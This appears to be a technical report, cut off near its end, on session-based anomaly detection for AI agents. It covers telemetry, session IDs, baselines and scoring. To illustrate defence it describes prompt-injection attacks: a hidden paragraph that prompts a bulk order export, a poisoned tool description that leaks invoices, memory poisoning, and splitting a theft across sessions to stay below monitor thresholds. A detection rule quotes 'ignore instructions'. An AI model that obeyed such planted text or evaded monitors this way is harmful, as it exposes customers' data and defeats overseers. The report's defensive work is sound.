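# Session-based anomaly detection for AI applications

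## What the monitor does and where the method comes from

Session-based anomaly detection looks for attacks on an AI application by comparing each run with earlier ones. A session monitor collects everything the application did in one conversation or task, measures how far that run departs from the usual pattern, and raises an alert when the departure is large. The monitor doesn't need a description of the attack beforehand. The idea is much older than language models, and security teams have long monitored employees' accounts this way. In 2025, researchers and software vendors began to apply it to AI agents.

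An agent is an AI application in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool call consists of one request to an outside function, such as reading a file or sending a message, its arguments (the file name, the recipient), and the result. The result goes into the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This causes problems because the model cannot reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions it should follow.

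### A support agent with six tools

Take an invented online shop whose agent answers customers' e-mails. It has six tools:

- search_orders finds orders by e-mail address or order number;
- read_order opens one order;
- search_help looks through the shop's help articles;
- draft_reply writes an answer;
- send_reply sends it;
- export_orders writes orders to a file and returns a download link. Employees use it when they ask the agent for the monthly figures.

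A session is all the messages and tool calls that belong to one task. For example, when a customer asks a shop's AI agent where a parcel is, the agent finds the order, opens it, looks up delivery times, drafts an answer and sends it. The shop's software attaches the same session ID to every event, so the events can later be joined into an ordered record called the session's trace.

The next customer also asks about a parcel. Below the question, a paragraph in pale type tells automated assistants that the shop's new address check requires a full order file with every reply. The agent complies. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent will serve the attacker's purpose. A session in which the agent acts on such instructions is a hijacked session.

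| Step | Ordinary session | Hijacked session | Why a check on the hijacked step alone passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_orders, customer's address | search_orders, customer's address | Nearly every session begins this way |
| 2 | read_order, one order | read_order, one order | The order belongs to the customer |
| 3 | search_help, "delivery times" | export_orders, all orders | The agent has permission, and employees export every month |
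| 4 | draft_reply | draft_reply, with a download link | The text is polite and the link leads to the shop's own site |
| 5 | send_reply, to the customer | send_reply, to the customer | The recipient is the person who wrote in |

A filter on incoming messages might have caught the planted paragraph, but it would have had to recognise text that reads like office procedure and contains no stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions.

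Suppose the shop has 10,000 earlier sessions on file. The agent replied to a customer in 9,900 of them and exported orders in 40, each time for an employee. No session contains both actions. The export is rare but permitted, and replying is the most ordinary thing the agent does, but a session monitor can detect the unusual combination when both occur in one session. The monitor learns a model of normal behaviour, called the baseline, from past sessions, ideally ones free of attacks. It then computes an anomaly score, which measures how far a new session lies from the baseline, and raises an alert if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

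The shop could and should have blocked this attack with one line of configuration that forbids exports in sessions started by a customer. When someone can foresee a dangerous combination, a rule that forbids it takes less work and is more reliable than a monitor that notices it afterwards. The monitor is useful for combinations that nobody thought to forbid, and an agent with even a few dozen tools has a great many of those.

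### Evidence that the pattern is real

Researchers have carried out very similar attacks on commercial products. At the Black Hat conference in 2025, the security startup Zenity showed that an outsider could hijack customer-service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and obtain a company's entire customer database, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. Zenity says a patch has since fixed the flaw. In April 2026, the firm Capsule Security found that text in public web forms could make agents on Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce reveal corporate data, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches.

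These findings come from people who were looking for weaknesses. It is harder to know how often criminals do the same. Google told SecurityWeek that adversaries rarely use prompt injection in the wild. By the following summer, Microsoft (2026) reported in a post on its incident-response work that a related technique had appeared that year in attacks on a growing range of company agents.

The post describes an attack on a finance team's agent that checks supplier invoices. One of the agent's tools comes from an outside provider over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer on the provider's side edits the tool's description, which the model reads to learn how to call the tool, and hides an instruction in it to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them, and attach the summary as an extra argument to every call. When an analyst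 asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows the hidden instruction, the provider's server records the summary for the attacker, and the analyst gets an answer that shows no sign of the attack. The team has approved the tool, the database query runs with the analyst's own permissions, and the outbound call goes to a server on the allowlist. Microsoft points out that each action is legitimate on its own.

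Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* concludes that guardrails on single actions or prompts are not enough, and that a defender has to analyse the whole run. Snowflake is about to sell such an analysis, so its claim alone would be weak evidence, but the invoice case supports the conclusion.

### Known attacks and unknown ones

The designers of a monitor that examines whole sessions must still decide what it should look for. Computer security has two approaches to this, and the choice between them affects what the monitor can guarantee.

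In misuse detection, the defender describes what an attack looks like, as a phrase, a network address or a sequence of actions, and the detector raises an alert on a match. Anything that matches no description passes as normal. A classifier trained on past injections is also a form of misuse detection, even though it can recognise wording somewhat different from its examples. Snowflake's product reads entire runs, but it is still mostly misuse detection because it looks for categories of danger that its designers have defined.

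In anomaly detection, the defender models normal use and flags whatever falls outside it, without using a list of attacks.

In the shop, misuse detection would stop an attacker who reuses a known injection word for word, and the alert would show which description it matched. It would miss an attacker who rewrites the injection as office procedure. Anomaly detection doesn't depend on the wording, so it would catch the export in either case. But a monitor that models only which tools the agent calls, and in what order, would miss a smaller request, such as planted text that tells the agent to look up the order of a woman named in the message and include her home address in the reply. The agent would call search_orders, read_order, draft_reply and send_reply, just as it does all day.

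Anomaly detection also raises false alarms, because an unusual session isn't necessarily malicious. For example, a business customer makes a legitimate request for a list of everything it bought last year, and the agent exports the orders and sends the link. The monitor raises an alert because no earlier session looks like that. A harmless session that resembles an attack is called a hard negative. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the alerts analysts receive are false.

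Vendors therefore tend to run both kinds of detection. Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection in April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* notes that it works alongside an existing service that looks for specific warning signs, such as connections to IP addresses already linked to crime. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which monitors how accounts and agents sign in, also does both, according to its documentation. It can flag an agent that departs from its own baseline by trying to reach resources it does not usually access or signing in far more often than usual. It can also flag an agent whose activity fits an attack pattern Microsoft already knows.

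### From Denning's profiles to agents

The anomaly detection part of the method goes back to *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. In her model, subjects (mostly users) act on objects (files, programs, devices) in a computer. Each action leaves an audit record of who did what to which object, when, what resources it took and whether it failed. From these records the system builds profiles, which are statistical descriptions of how a subject normally behaves towards an object. It then compares each new record with the relevant profile, updates the profile, and reports an anomaly when the behaviour differs too much from the profile. The model does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness that the intruder exploits or the kind of intrusion.

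"Too far" can have an exact meaning. In one of the statistical tests that Denning proposed, the system keeps the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of some count, and flags a new value x when

|x − μ| > d·σ

for a chosen d. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value from the same distribution lands outside that range with a probability of at most 1/d², whatever the distribution's shape. With d = 4 the ceiling is 1/16, or 6.25%, and for most real counts the actual share is far smaller. If the shop's agent opens 1.3 orders per session on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the upper limit at d = 4 is 3.7. A session that opens four orders is already an anomaly, and one that opens thirty is a glaring one.

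"An Intrusion-Detection Model" (Denning, 1987) describes an audit record whose fields match those of a tool call almost one for one. The threats it describes are also familiar. One example is a legitimate user who leaks documents and can be detected because he logs in at odd hours or sends data to a printer he does not normally use.

Later work profiled programs instead of people. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, for example, modelled the short sequences of system calls that a program makes when it is running normally. Commercial products still mainly profiled people. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) builds a baseline for each employee account, machine and service account, and looks for departures from it over weeks or months. Chelmo (2026), in *What’s New in New-Scale April 2026*, says that his employer, the vendor Exabeam, developed UEBA more than a decade ago to find insider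 threats that other tools miss. The reasoning was that a valid password is weak evidence of legitimate use, because a thief may have stolen it or its owner may have turned against the company.

The same reasoning carries over to an agent, which acts with permissions that its company gave it on purpose. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at the vendor Securonix, argues that access controls can establish whether an agent may open a document store, while its history has to establish whether opening it now makes sense. The extension to agents came quickly:

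- In September 2025 Exabeam connected its analytics to the Google platform now named Gemini Enterprise, and by its own account was the first to apply UEBA to agents, as Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* (2026) relates.
- In October 2025 came an academic counterpart. *TraceAegis* (2025) derives constraints from the traces of normal agent runs and treats violations of them as anomalies.
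- In April 2026 Exabeam added ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to the tools it covers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026).
- In August 2026 Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposed a common format for recording and exchanging agents' behavioural events. It is one person's submission, not a standard, and the field has not even agreed on its name: Hunt uses the same four letters for "Agent and Entity Behaviour Analytics".

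Some UEBA practices do not suit AI agents. An employee who is busy at three in the morning is worth checking, but an agent may work around the clock and call dozens of services within seconds as part of a single job. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by a security officer at Exabeam, concludes that the monitor must compare each agent with its own past behavior and should also check whether the sequence of actions fits the agent's task.

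This second point makes the session the unit of comparison, whereas UEBA mostly profiles an identity over time. The shop's agent uses the same account and order database on the day of the attack as on every other day, so a profile of its sign-ins would probably show nothing unusual, even though much of the attack is visible in the trace of that session. Google's service analyses the logs and traces of agent sessions after the fact, as Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains.

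Practice lags behind the product announcements. In November 2026 the vendor Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that 43.6% of them had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that about three quarters said their organisations keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half do so for agents. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at baselining agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments collected by a company that sells behavioural monitoring, and they are better evidence that organisations are uncertain about baselining agents than that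 they are good at it.

### The assumption underneath

The method's founding assumption is Denning's hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses requires using the system abnormally. For agents, this means that an attack makes a session look different from normal ones, and that most of the differences that matter are rare in normal use. Either part can be wrong. For example, if a hundred business customers a day asked the shop for their order lists, the theft of the order table would not stand out from those requests.

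Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) observe in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. The record of its tool calls is therefore a natural place to look for traces of the attack. One of their detectors uses only which tools the agent called and general features such as the length of the run and the size of the results, without reading any message text. On AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

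Hijacks therefore changed the pattern of calls. But the detector had learned from labelled examples of attacks, which a monitor with only a baseline does not have. And because a language model wrote the runs, real attacks may change the pattern less.

Some attacks may leave almost no trace in the tool calls. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, a user asked Google's Gemini for a customer's bank account and received the attacker's account instead. The harm was in the answer, and the tool calls behind it may have looked normal. The invoice attack is an intermediate case. The agent called approved tools and contacted no new server, so a list of tool names might look normal. But the agent fetched thirty invoices for a question about one supplier, and a call to the outside tool included an argument that earlier calls had not. A monitor can flag that only if it has a record of the arguments.

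## Recording runs and grouping them into sessions

A session monitor can only analyze what the agent's software recorded during the run, so the builder first has to decide what each event includes and which events belong to the same session.

### The fields of an event

An event is one entry in the record, such as a message or a tool call. The table lists the fields a session monitor needs, with their OpenTelemetry names in the middle column. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one operation.

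| Field | OpenTelemetry name | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | gen_ai.conversation.id | Nobody can join the export to the reply |
| Event ID and parent event | part of every span | A helper agent's calls lose their link to the agent that started it |
| Start and end time | part of every span | The order of the calls becomes guesswork |
| User, and who or what started the session | user.id for the user | An export for a customer looks like one for an employee |
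| Agent and its version | gen_ai.agent.id, .name and .version | A new release can look like an attack |
| Model version | gen_ai.response.model | A change of model can look like an attack |
| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name | There is no sequence of actions to compare |
| Arguments | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Exporting one customer's orders looks like exporting everyone's |
| Result, or its length | gen_ai.tool.call.result (no field for length) | Fetching thirty invoices looks like fetching one |
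| Outcome | error.type when a call fails | A refused export counts the same as a completed one |

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model name the software requested and the name of the model that responded. The requested name can be less specific ("gpt-4" instead of "gpt-4-0613"), so the responding model's name is the one to keep.

In the shop's hijacked session, every event has the same session ID (S-7041), user (a customer, by e-mail), agent (support-agent 3.2) and model version. The other fields look like this:

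| Event | Parent | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result length, characters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:14:02 | none (incoming e-mail) | none | 1,140 | received |
| 2 | 1 | 10:14:03 | search_orders | customer's address | 310 | success |
| 3 | 1 | 10:14:05 | read_order | order 58213 | 920 | success |
| 4 | 1 | 10:14:08 | export_orders | range: all | 96 | success |
| 5 | 1 | 10:14:12 | draft_reply | text with a link | 655 | success |
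| 6 | 1 | 10:14:15 | send_reply | customer's address | 15 | success |

The export returns only a download link, so its result is one of the shortest in the session, even though the linked file contains every order the shop has. Result length is a useful field, but a tool that reads or moves data should also report how many records it read or moved.

### What OpenTelemetry specifies

OpenTelemetry's conversation ID identifies a conversation, session or thread and connects the messages in it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the ID, like the agent's name and version, on the record of an agent's run only "when available". If the agent framework or the model provider keeps the conversation history, the recording library should fill in the ID. Developers who manage the history themselves may choose to add it. A log can therefore follow the conventions and still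 contain no session ID.

Recording messages and system instructions is opt-in. The conventions also advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Without them, the log may lack the edited description behind an attack like the one on the invoice agent. A system can keep this evidence with little extra storage by saving each version of a description once and attaching a short fingerprint of it to every session that used it.

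The conventions are not yet stable. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, which still labels them "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on vendor TrueFoundry's blog. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now marks the current fields as moved and shows that names have changed before, as when gen_ai.system became gen_ai.provider.name. Libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep writing the old format until an operator opts in to the new one, so two agents in one company can use different names for the same thing. Library coverage is also uneven. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, describes the recording library for OpenAI's models as the most mature and says that community libraries cover Anthropic and AWS Bedrock.

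A builder can handle this by storing the version of the conventions with each event and translating incoming field names into the ones the monitor uses. Otherwise a routine library upgrade may leave a field empty, and the monitor will compare sessions that have that data with sessions that don't.

### Request, session, task, user or agent

Once the events are recorded, the monitor can group them in several ways. Each grouping makes some attacks easier to find and others harder.

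| Unit | What it brings out | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One strange message or call | The combination of an export and a reply in separate requests |
| Session | Combinations and sequences within one conversation | A theft spread over many short sessions |
| Task | Actions that don't fit the assignment | A slow build-up from one task to the next |
| User | Repeated small thefts from one account | A planted instruction in an innocent user's session, lost in a long history |
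| Agent | A sudden change in everything the agent does | One hijacked session among thousands |

Ordinary monitoring software tends to track individual requests. *Conversation ID and agent session tracking with RUM and OpenTelemetry* (2026), a tutorial from the monitoring vendor Dynatrace, explains that each exchange in a chat is a separate web request with its own trace ID. A "trace" in OpenTelemetry therefore usually covers one exchange, but in this report a session's trace covers all the exchanges in the session.

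Suppose an attacker wants the home addresses of thirty of the shop's customers. If one e-mail asks for all thirty, the agent opens thirty orders in one session, far above the limit of 3.7 calculated earlier. If thirty e-mails ask for one address each, the agent opens two orders in each session, the sender's and the victim's, which is below the limit. Grouping by user catches this if all the e-mails come from one account.

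If they come from thirty accounts, even the agent's daily total does not help much. Suppose the shop has 400 ordinary sessions that day, averaging 1.3 orders each, and the attacker adds 30 sessions with two orders each. The agent opens about 580 orders. For 430 ordinary sessions, the expected number is 559, with a standard deviation of about 12 if sessions are independent of one another. The excess of 21 orders is less than two standard deviations, so a monitor with a threshold of four standard deviations would not raise an alert. The theft can be detected because each of the attacker's sessions opened an order belonging to someone other than the sender, and the log must contain enough information to establish that.

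Long sessions cause false alarms and make real attacks harder to find. Suppose an employee keeps one chat open all day, exports the monthly figures at nine and has the agent answer a customer at three. The session raises a false alarm because it contains both an export and a reply to a customer. In a session of 200 calls, five hijacked calls are only 2.5% of the total and barely change the session's averages.

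Cutting the session into tasks solves both problems if the software knows where a task begins. A new support ticket is a clear boundary, but a pause is a poor one because an agent that waits overnight for a manager's approval is still on the same task. A contributor's *Proposal* to the OpenTelemetry project says that agents may run for hours or days and resume later, and that one user may have a coding thread and a testing thread open in the same workspace. Because a conversation ID separates those two threads, the proposal adds a wider session ID that can span conversations, and a "workflow" record for each coordinated piece of work. The proposal's pull request is closed, but OpenTelemetry's list of fields now includes one for a workflow's name.

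For most applications, it is best to record every available identifier on every event and choose the grouping later, because an event without a user ID can't be added to a user's total afterwards. The session can remain the main unit, with totals also computed per user and per agent.

### Sub-agents, short-lived agents and memory

Many agents hand part of their work to other agents. Suppose the shop adds a reporting agent, and the support agent asks it for the export instead of calling export_orders itself. If the reporting agent starts its own session, the export is in one session and the reply in another. Each session looks ordinary, and neither contains the combination that revealed the attack. A sub-agent therefore has to inherit the session ID of the agent that called it, and its first event has to identify the call that started it.

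Developers often improvise these links. In the web publishing system Drupal, parent and sub-agent calls shared a thread ID, but the software wrote it into free-form tags with undocumented prefixes. Drupal's change request *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* reports that every dashboard had to parse the prefixes and rebuild the grouping itself. One update had already introduced a prefix that no existing dashboard read. A session monitor that depended on those tags would have lost part of its sessions without any error message.

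Short-lived agents are hard to trace. A software company's security chief described to Help Net Security AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may have the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. The program that creates such an agent should therefore log an event before the agent acts, recording the new agent's ID, its parent, the user whose permissions it will use and the text of its assignment. The assignment matters because a record that the agent opened a file doesn't show why.

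When an agent has memory, the cause of a harmful action can be in an earlier session. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes between sessions. An e-mail on Monday can make it save a note that customers of a certain company should receive a full order file. On Thursday an innocent customer writes in, and the agent follows the note. The harmful export is recorded in Thursday's session, but the e-mail that caused it is in Monday's, along with a harmless-looking write to memory. For an analyst to trace the export back to the e-mail, memory reads and writes need to be recorded as separate events, and each stored note needs the ID of the session that wrote it.

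### Who issues the session ID

Commercial products often rely on the application to supply the session ID. The security vendor Akto's service checks prompts against the history of the whole session only if the request has a session ID in a header, according to Akto's *Session-Based Guardrails*. Otherwise it checks each prompt alone. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Sessions and API Application Views*, the company's system groups calls by a transaction ID that the application sends, and generates a new one for every call if none arrives. The screen still shows sessions, but each contains a single call. The shop's normal sessions have about five tool calls, so if the average suddenly falls to one, the likely cause is a lost ID.

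An ID that comes from the user's device can't be trusted by itself. In the Dynatrace tutorial, the browser page creates a random identifier and sends it with each request. This is fine for finding out why a chatbot is slow, but a hostile user can edit the request. They can send a new ID each time to split one attack into many one-step sessions, or use someone else's ID to mix hostile events into that person's record.

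The server should issue the session ID, tie it to the authenticated user and reject it when it arrives from anyone else. It can store any ID the client sends in a separate field. Indirect prompt injection is less of a concern here, because the attacker usually can't set the ID directly. But the program around the model must supply the ID, because if the model fills it in as part of a tool call, planted text may cause it to write a different one.

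Even a sound ID can be lost before it is logged. Pydantic AI, the agent framework in the tutorial, overwrites the application's conversation ID with its own. Dynatrace works around this by keeping the application's ID in a private field and copying it back just before the records leave the program. A simple test is to run a conversation with a known number of tool calls and check that they all appear under one ID.

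### When calls and results come apart

A second identifier connects each tool call with its result, but matching by it can fail when it is missing or repeated. AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, comes with recorded runs of agents based on several language models. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,686 of these recordings, and in an early version of their study, a program matched each call to its result by the tool-call identifier. That identifier was empty in the runs with Google's Gemini models and repeated within some runs with OpenAI's GPT models, so the program matched the affected calls to the results of other calls.

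A program that stores results by identifier keeps only one result for each. If the identifier is empty for the whole session, each new result overwrites the last, and every call ends up with the final one. In the shop, all five tool calls would appear to have returned the 15-character confirmation from send_reply. The program doesn't crash, and the trace still has the right tools in the right order.

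The researchers changed the program to match calls and results by position, added an automatic check, and stopped cutting results off at 2,000 characters. These corrections changed the content of the results in 413 traces, about 15%, and the recorded lengths in 408. The mistake had also affected detectors that read no text, because several of them use result lengths. It depended on which model had produced the run, so a baseline built from such data could include quirks of a provider's software as if they were the agent's behaviour.

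Matching results to calls by position is safe for recordings in which each result follows its call, but an agent that makes several calls at once may receive the results in a different order. For live recording, it is better for the program that executes the tools to give each call its own ID and record both the call and its result under that ID, with the provider's identifier as an extra field. The monitor should also reject empty or repeated IDs and check that a session has as many results as calls. Even a stray space can break an exact match. In the example message in OpenTelemetry's conventions, the identifier in the tool's response begins with a space that the identifier in the call doesn't have.

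### What a deployed service needs before it starts

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which analyses agent sessions in several layers, has a long list of conditions. According to Google Cloud, an agent qualifies only if:

- it runs on Google's Agent Runtime, and its developers built it with version 1.2 or later of the Agent Development Kit for Python (Google recommends 2.1.0 or later);
- OpenTelemetry tracing and logging are on, and no setting switches tracing off;
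- the records include the text of prompts and responses;
- the logs and the traces are in Google's US multi-region storage, both in the same region;
- the service's scanners have permission to read them, and the analytics functions for that storage are on;
- the agent has already produced some data.

An agent that fails any of these conditions doesn't appear in the service's list. The default settings make this likely. Google Cloud's *Set up tracing* explains that the main telemetry switch leaves out prompts and responses, and that a second setting adds them along with user IDs. A team that turns on only the first will have working logs, but the anomaly service won't find its agent. An agent that qualifies appears in the list as "monitored", but the service analyses nothing until someone enables it.

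The list can't show which agents are missing from it, so a security team needs its own inventory to compare with it. The conditions also exclude many agents, including those on other companies' platforms and those whose owners have to keep their logs in Europe.

### Full content or metadata only

Requiring prompts and responses to be recorded creates a privacy risk. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. In the shop, a full log would gradually become a second copy of the customer database, including names, addresses and complaints, and more people would probably read it than the original. Metadata (tool names, times, lengths and outcomes) exposes much less.

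Metadata also reveals less about attacks than the full text does. Abbasi and colleagues compared the two on the AgentDojo recordings, using test runs whose attacker goals did not appear in training. Detectors that read tool names, argument counts and result lengths reached AUROCs between 0.645 and 0.719, while a simple classifier that read all the text reached 0.987. The gap probably exaggerates the value of content, because AgentDojo's attacks use a few fixed phrases that a text classifier can memorise. Attackers also have some control over the metadata, because the text they plant is part of a tool result and affects its length.

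A useful compromise between these levels is to record the user's request, the tool names and the arguments, but not the results. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request, reads only these and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the same recordings without any training on them. The detectors differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable alerts. Still, this score suggests that a team that can't record everything should leave out the tool results first. In an application like the shop's, those results also contain most of the data about other people.

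The log can record some facts about the content without storing the content itself. When the agent opens an order, the shop's software can check whether the order belongs to the person who wrote in and store only "yes" or "no". That field would expose the thirty-e-mail theft without putting any address in the log. For recipients, the software can store a keyed hash, a code that is always the same for a given address and that someone without the key can't reverse by trying likely addresses. But someone has to think of each check in advance.

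Another Google service, Agent Platform Threat Detection, processes data in memory and keeps nothing unless it finds an incident, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. This suits a search for malicious code in scripts, but a session monitor needs past sessions to learn from. Analysts who discover a new kind of attack also need stored sessions to check whether it had happened before.

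For an agent with access to sensitive data, a reasonable policy is to keep full content for a few weeks, accessible only to a small group of investigators, and to keep metadata and the derived fields for much longer. Palo Alto Networks' product can restrict prompts and responses to authorised staff. Wang advises deciding, before anyone turns on content recording, which environments may record content, what the software filters or shortens, where the data may go, how long it stays and who can retrieve it. If the software shortens long results, it should record the original length first, or an export of the whole order table may look no bigger than a long e-mail.

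## Building a baseline from counts and call sequences

A builder can make a baseline from an agent's recorded sessions. The simplest baselines use counts, such as the number of calls in a session, and sequences, such as which call usually follows which. Both take little compute. Graph, automaton and neural detectors can represent more of a run, but a builder who hasn't tried counts and sequences can't tell whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

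### Preparing the sessions

The work goes in this order:

1. Collect finished sessions over at least one full business cycle. The shop's employees export orders once a month, so two weeks of sessions may contain no export at all.
2. Remove known attacks, security tests, load tests and sessions with missing events.
3. Split the rest by agent and type of task.
4. Set some sessions aside for calibration, usually the most recent ones.
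5. Compute the features of each remaining session, such as its number of calls.
6. Fit the model. For simple models this means storing medians or counting transitions.
7. Score the calibration sessions. The builder needs these scores to set the threshold, because they show how high harmless sessions score when they played no part in the fitting.

Removing attacks from the training data matters most when the model is a list of every sequence that occurred in past sessions, because one missed attack puts its sequence on the list. But if the builder deletes harmless sessions because they look odd, the next similar session will raise a false alarm. A sensible check is to fit the model once, read the fifty highest-scoring sessions in the training data, remove any that are attacks, and fit the model again.

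The calibration sessions should differ from the training sessions as much as future sessions will. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured the effect of task overlap on classifiers trained on labelled attacks. A classifier that used only tool names, a code for the arguments and the length of results reached an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and test data, but 0.640 on tasks absent from training. It had partly learned which tools go with which task. Overlap can also distort a baseline. If forty near-identical sessions about one delayed delivery are split between the training and calibration sets, the calibration scores will be too low, and so will the threshold.

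### Count features

The table shows some common features for the shop's ordinary and hijacked sessions. It assumes that the help article is 2,400 characters long and that the shop has 58,000 orders on file.

| Feature | Ordinary session | Hijacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct tools | 5 | 5 |
| Repeated calls to the same tool | 0 | 0 |
| Failed calls | 0 | 0 |
| Arguments per call | 1 | 1 |
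| Share of calls that export or send | 20% | 40% |
| Characters in all results | 4,300 | 1,996 |
| Orders read or exported | 1 | 58,000 |

Only the share of calls that export or send and the number of orders point to the attack.

Published detectors use similar lists of features. Abbasi and colleagues use ten that don't name any tool, including the variety of tools and the average and maximum length of results. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists thirteen, including the error rate and the length of the longest argument. Another measures how densely a result is packed with commands. This is a useful sign of planted instructions, but the software has to compute it before discarding the text.

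*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) uses sixteen features, mainly from calls to the language model, such as token counts (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and response times. These features help to find an agent stuck in a loop. They are less dependable for security, because a busy model provider can slow down all of an afternoon's sessions.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) has the longest list, with 51 features. One is the entropy of the tool sequence, which measures how unpredictable the order of calls is. In the paper's example, a web agent with a hidden malicious function reads 47 files where a normal one reads 3, a difference that a single counter could catch. Every extra feature also adds a way for a harmless session to be flagged. If each of 51 independent features flagged 1%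 of harmless sessions, about 40% of those sessions would be flagged at least once, compared with just under 10% for ten features. Real features overlap, so the actual figures would be lower, but a short list chosen for the agent is usually the better start.

Counts also miss attacks that use the usual tools with different inputs. Such attacks make up most of the data behind Zavrak's figure of 0.640, and a classifier of the same design that read the arguments and results reached 0.891 on new tasks. Part of this gap may be due to the classifier recognising a language model's style, since the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight.

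### Putting counts on one scale

Forty calls and 4,300 characters aren't comparable until the monitor knows how much each number normally varies. Denning's test counts standard deviations from the mean, but a few extreme sessions in the training data can distort both. A robust score uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sessions from their own median:

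score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

In a normal distribution the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the factor makes the score readable as a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the shop has a second agent, which handles returns. Ten of its past sessions contain 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 calls. The median is 6 and the MAD is 2. A new session with 40 calls scores 0.6745 × 34 / 2, or about 11.5, which is far outside the normal range.

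Now suppose that an eleventh session with 200 calls, an attack nobody noticed, is also in the training data.

| Training data | Mean | Standard deviation | Ordinary score for 40 calls | Robust score for 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten normal sessions | 6 | 2 | 17 | 11.5 |
| The same ten and the missed attack | 23.6 | 58.5 | 0.28 | 11.5 |

If the baseline uses the mean and standard deviation, one missed attack makes the next one look normal. The robust score doesn't change, and it would remain reliable until attacks made up a large part of the data.

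The formula fails when more than half of the sessions have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This is common with counts. Most of the shop's sessions read one order, so any other number would get an infinite score. To prevent this, the builder can set a minimum for the MAD. Quantities that vary by a factor of a thousand or more, such as orders read or characters, also need to be converted to logarithms first. The base-10 logarithm of the hijacked session's 58,000 orders is 4.76, and that of the median, one order, is 0. With a minimum MAD of 0.3, which corresponds to a factor of two, the session scores 0.6745 × 4.76 / 0.3, or about 10.7.

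### Combining features with an isolation forest

A session can be slightly unusual in several ways without having an extreme value for any one feature. An isolation forest, introduced in 2008, combines the features by measuring how easily random cuts separate a session from the others. To build one tree, the program draws a random sample of sessions, then splits it in two at a random cut-off within the range of a randomly chosen feature. It splits each part the same way until every session is alone. Sessions with unusual values usually take fewer cuts to separate.

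The program builds many trees and averages the number of cuts, h, that it takes to isolate a session. The score is

s = 2^(−h / c(m))

where m is the size of the sample and c(m) is the average number of cuts to expect in a sample of that size. For 256 sessions c(m) is about 10.2. A session that stands alone after four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve cuts scores 0.44. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly, and scores below 0.5 suggest a normal session.

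The method is fast and tolerates a few attacks in the training data, but a session that is easy to isolate is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose the shop records whether each session exported orders and whether it replied to a customer. The hijacked session did both, so its only rare value is the export. An employee's monthly export has two rare values, the export and the missing reply, so random cuts tend to isolate it at least as quickly. The forest may therefore rank a routine export above the attack. The builder can add a feature for the combination of export and reply, or give employees' sessions a separate baseline.

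### A gateway study with session rules

Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, tested another way of combining features. They placed a gateway in front of Phi-3 Mini Instruct, a small language model, and sent its records to Elastic SIEM. SIEM stands for security information and event management, the software in which a security team collects and correlates its logs. Four rules examine activity within 60 seconds:

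- more than three phrases such as "ignore instructions" in one session;
- a session's refusal rate more than two standard deviations from the baseline;
- a token count more than 1.5 times the running median;
- documents from a high-risk source in more than two sessions.

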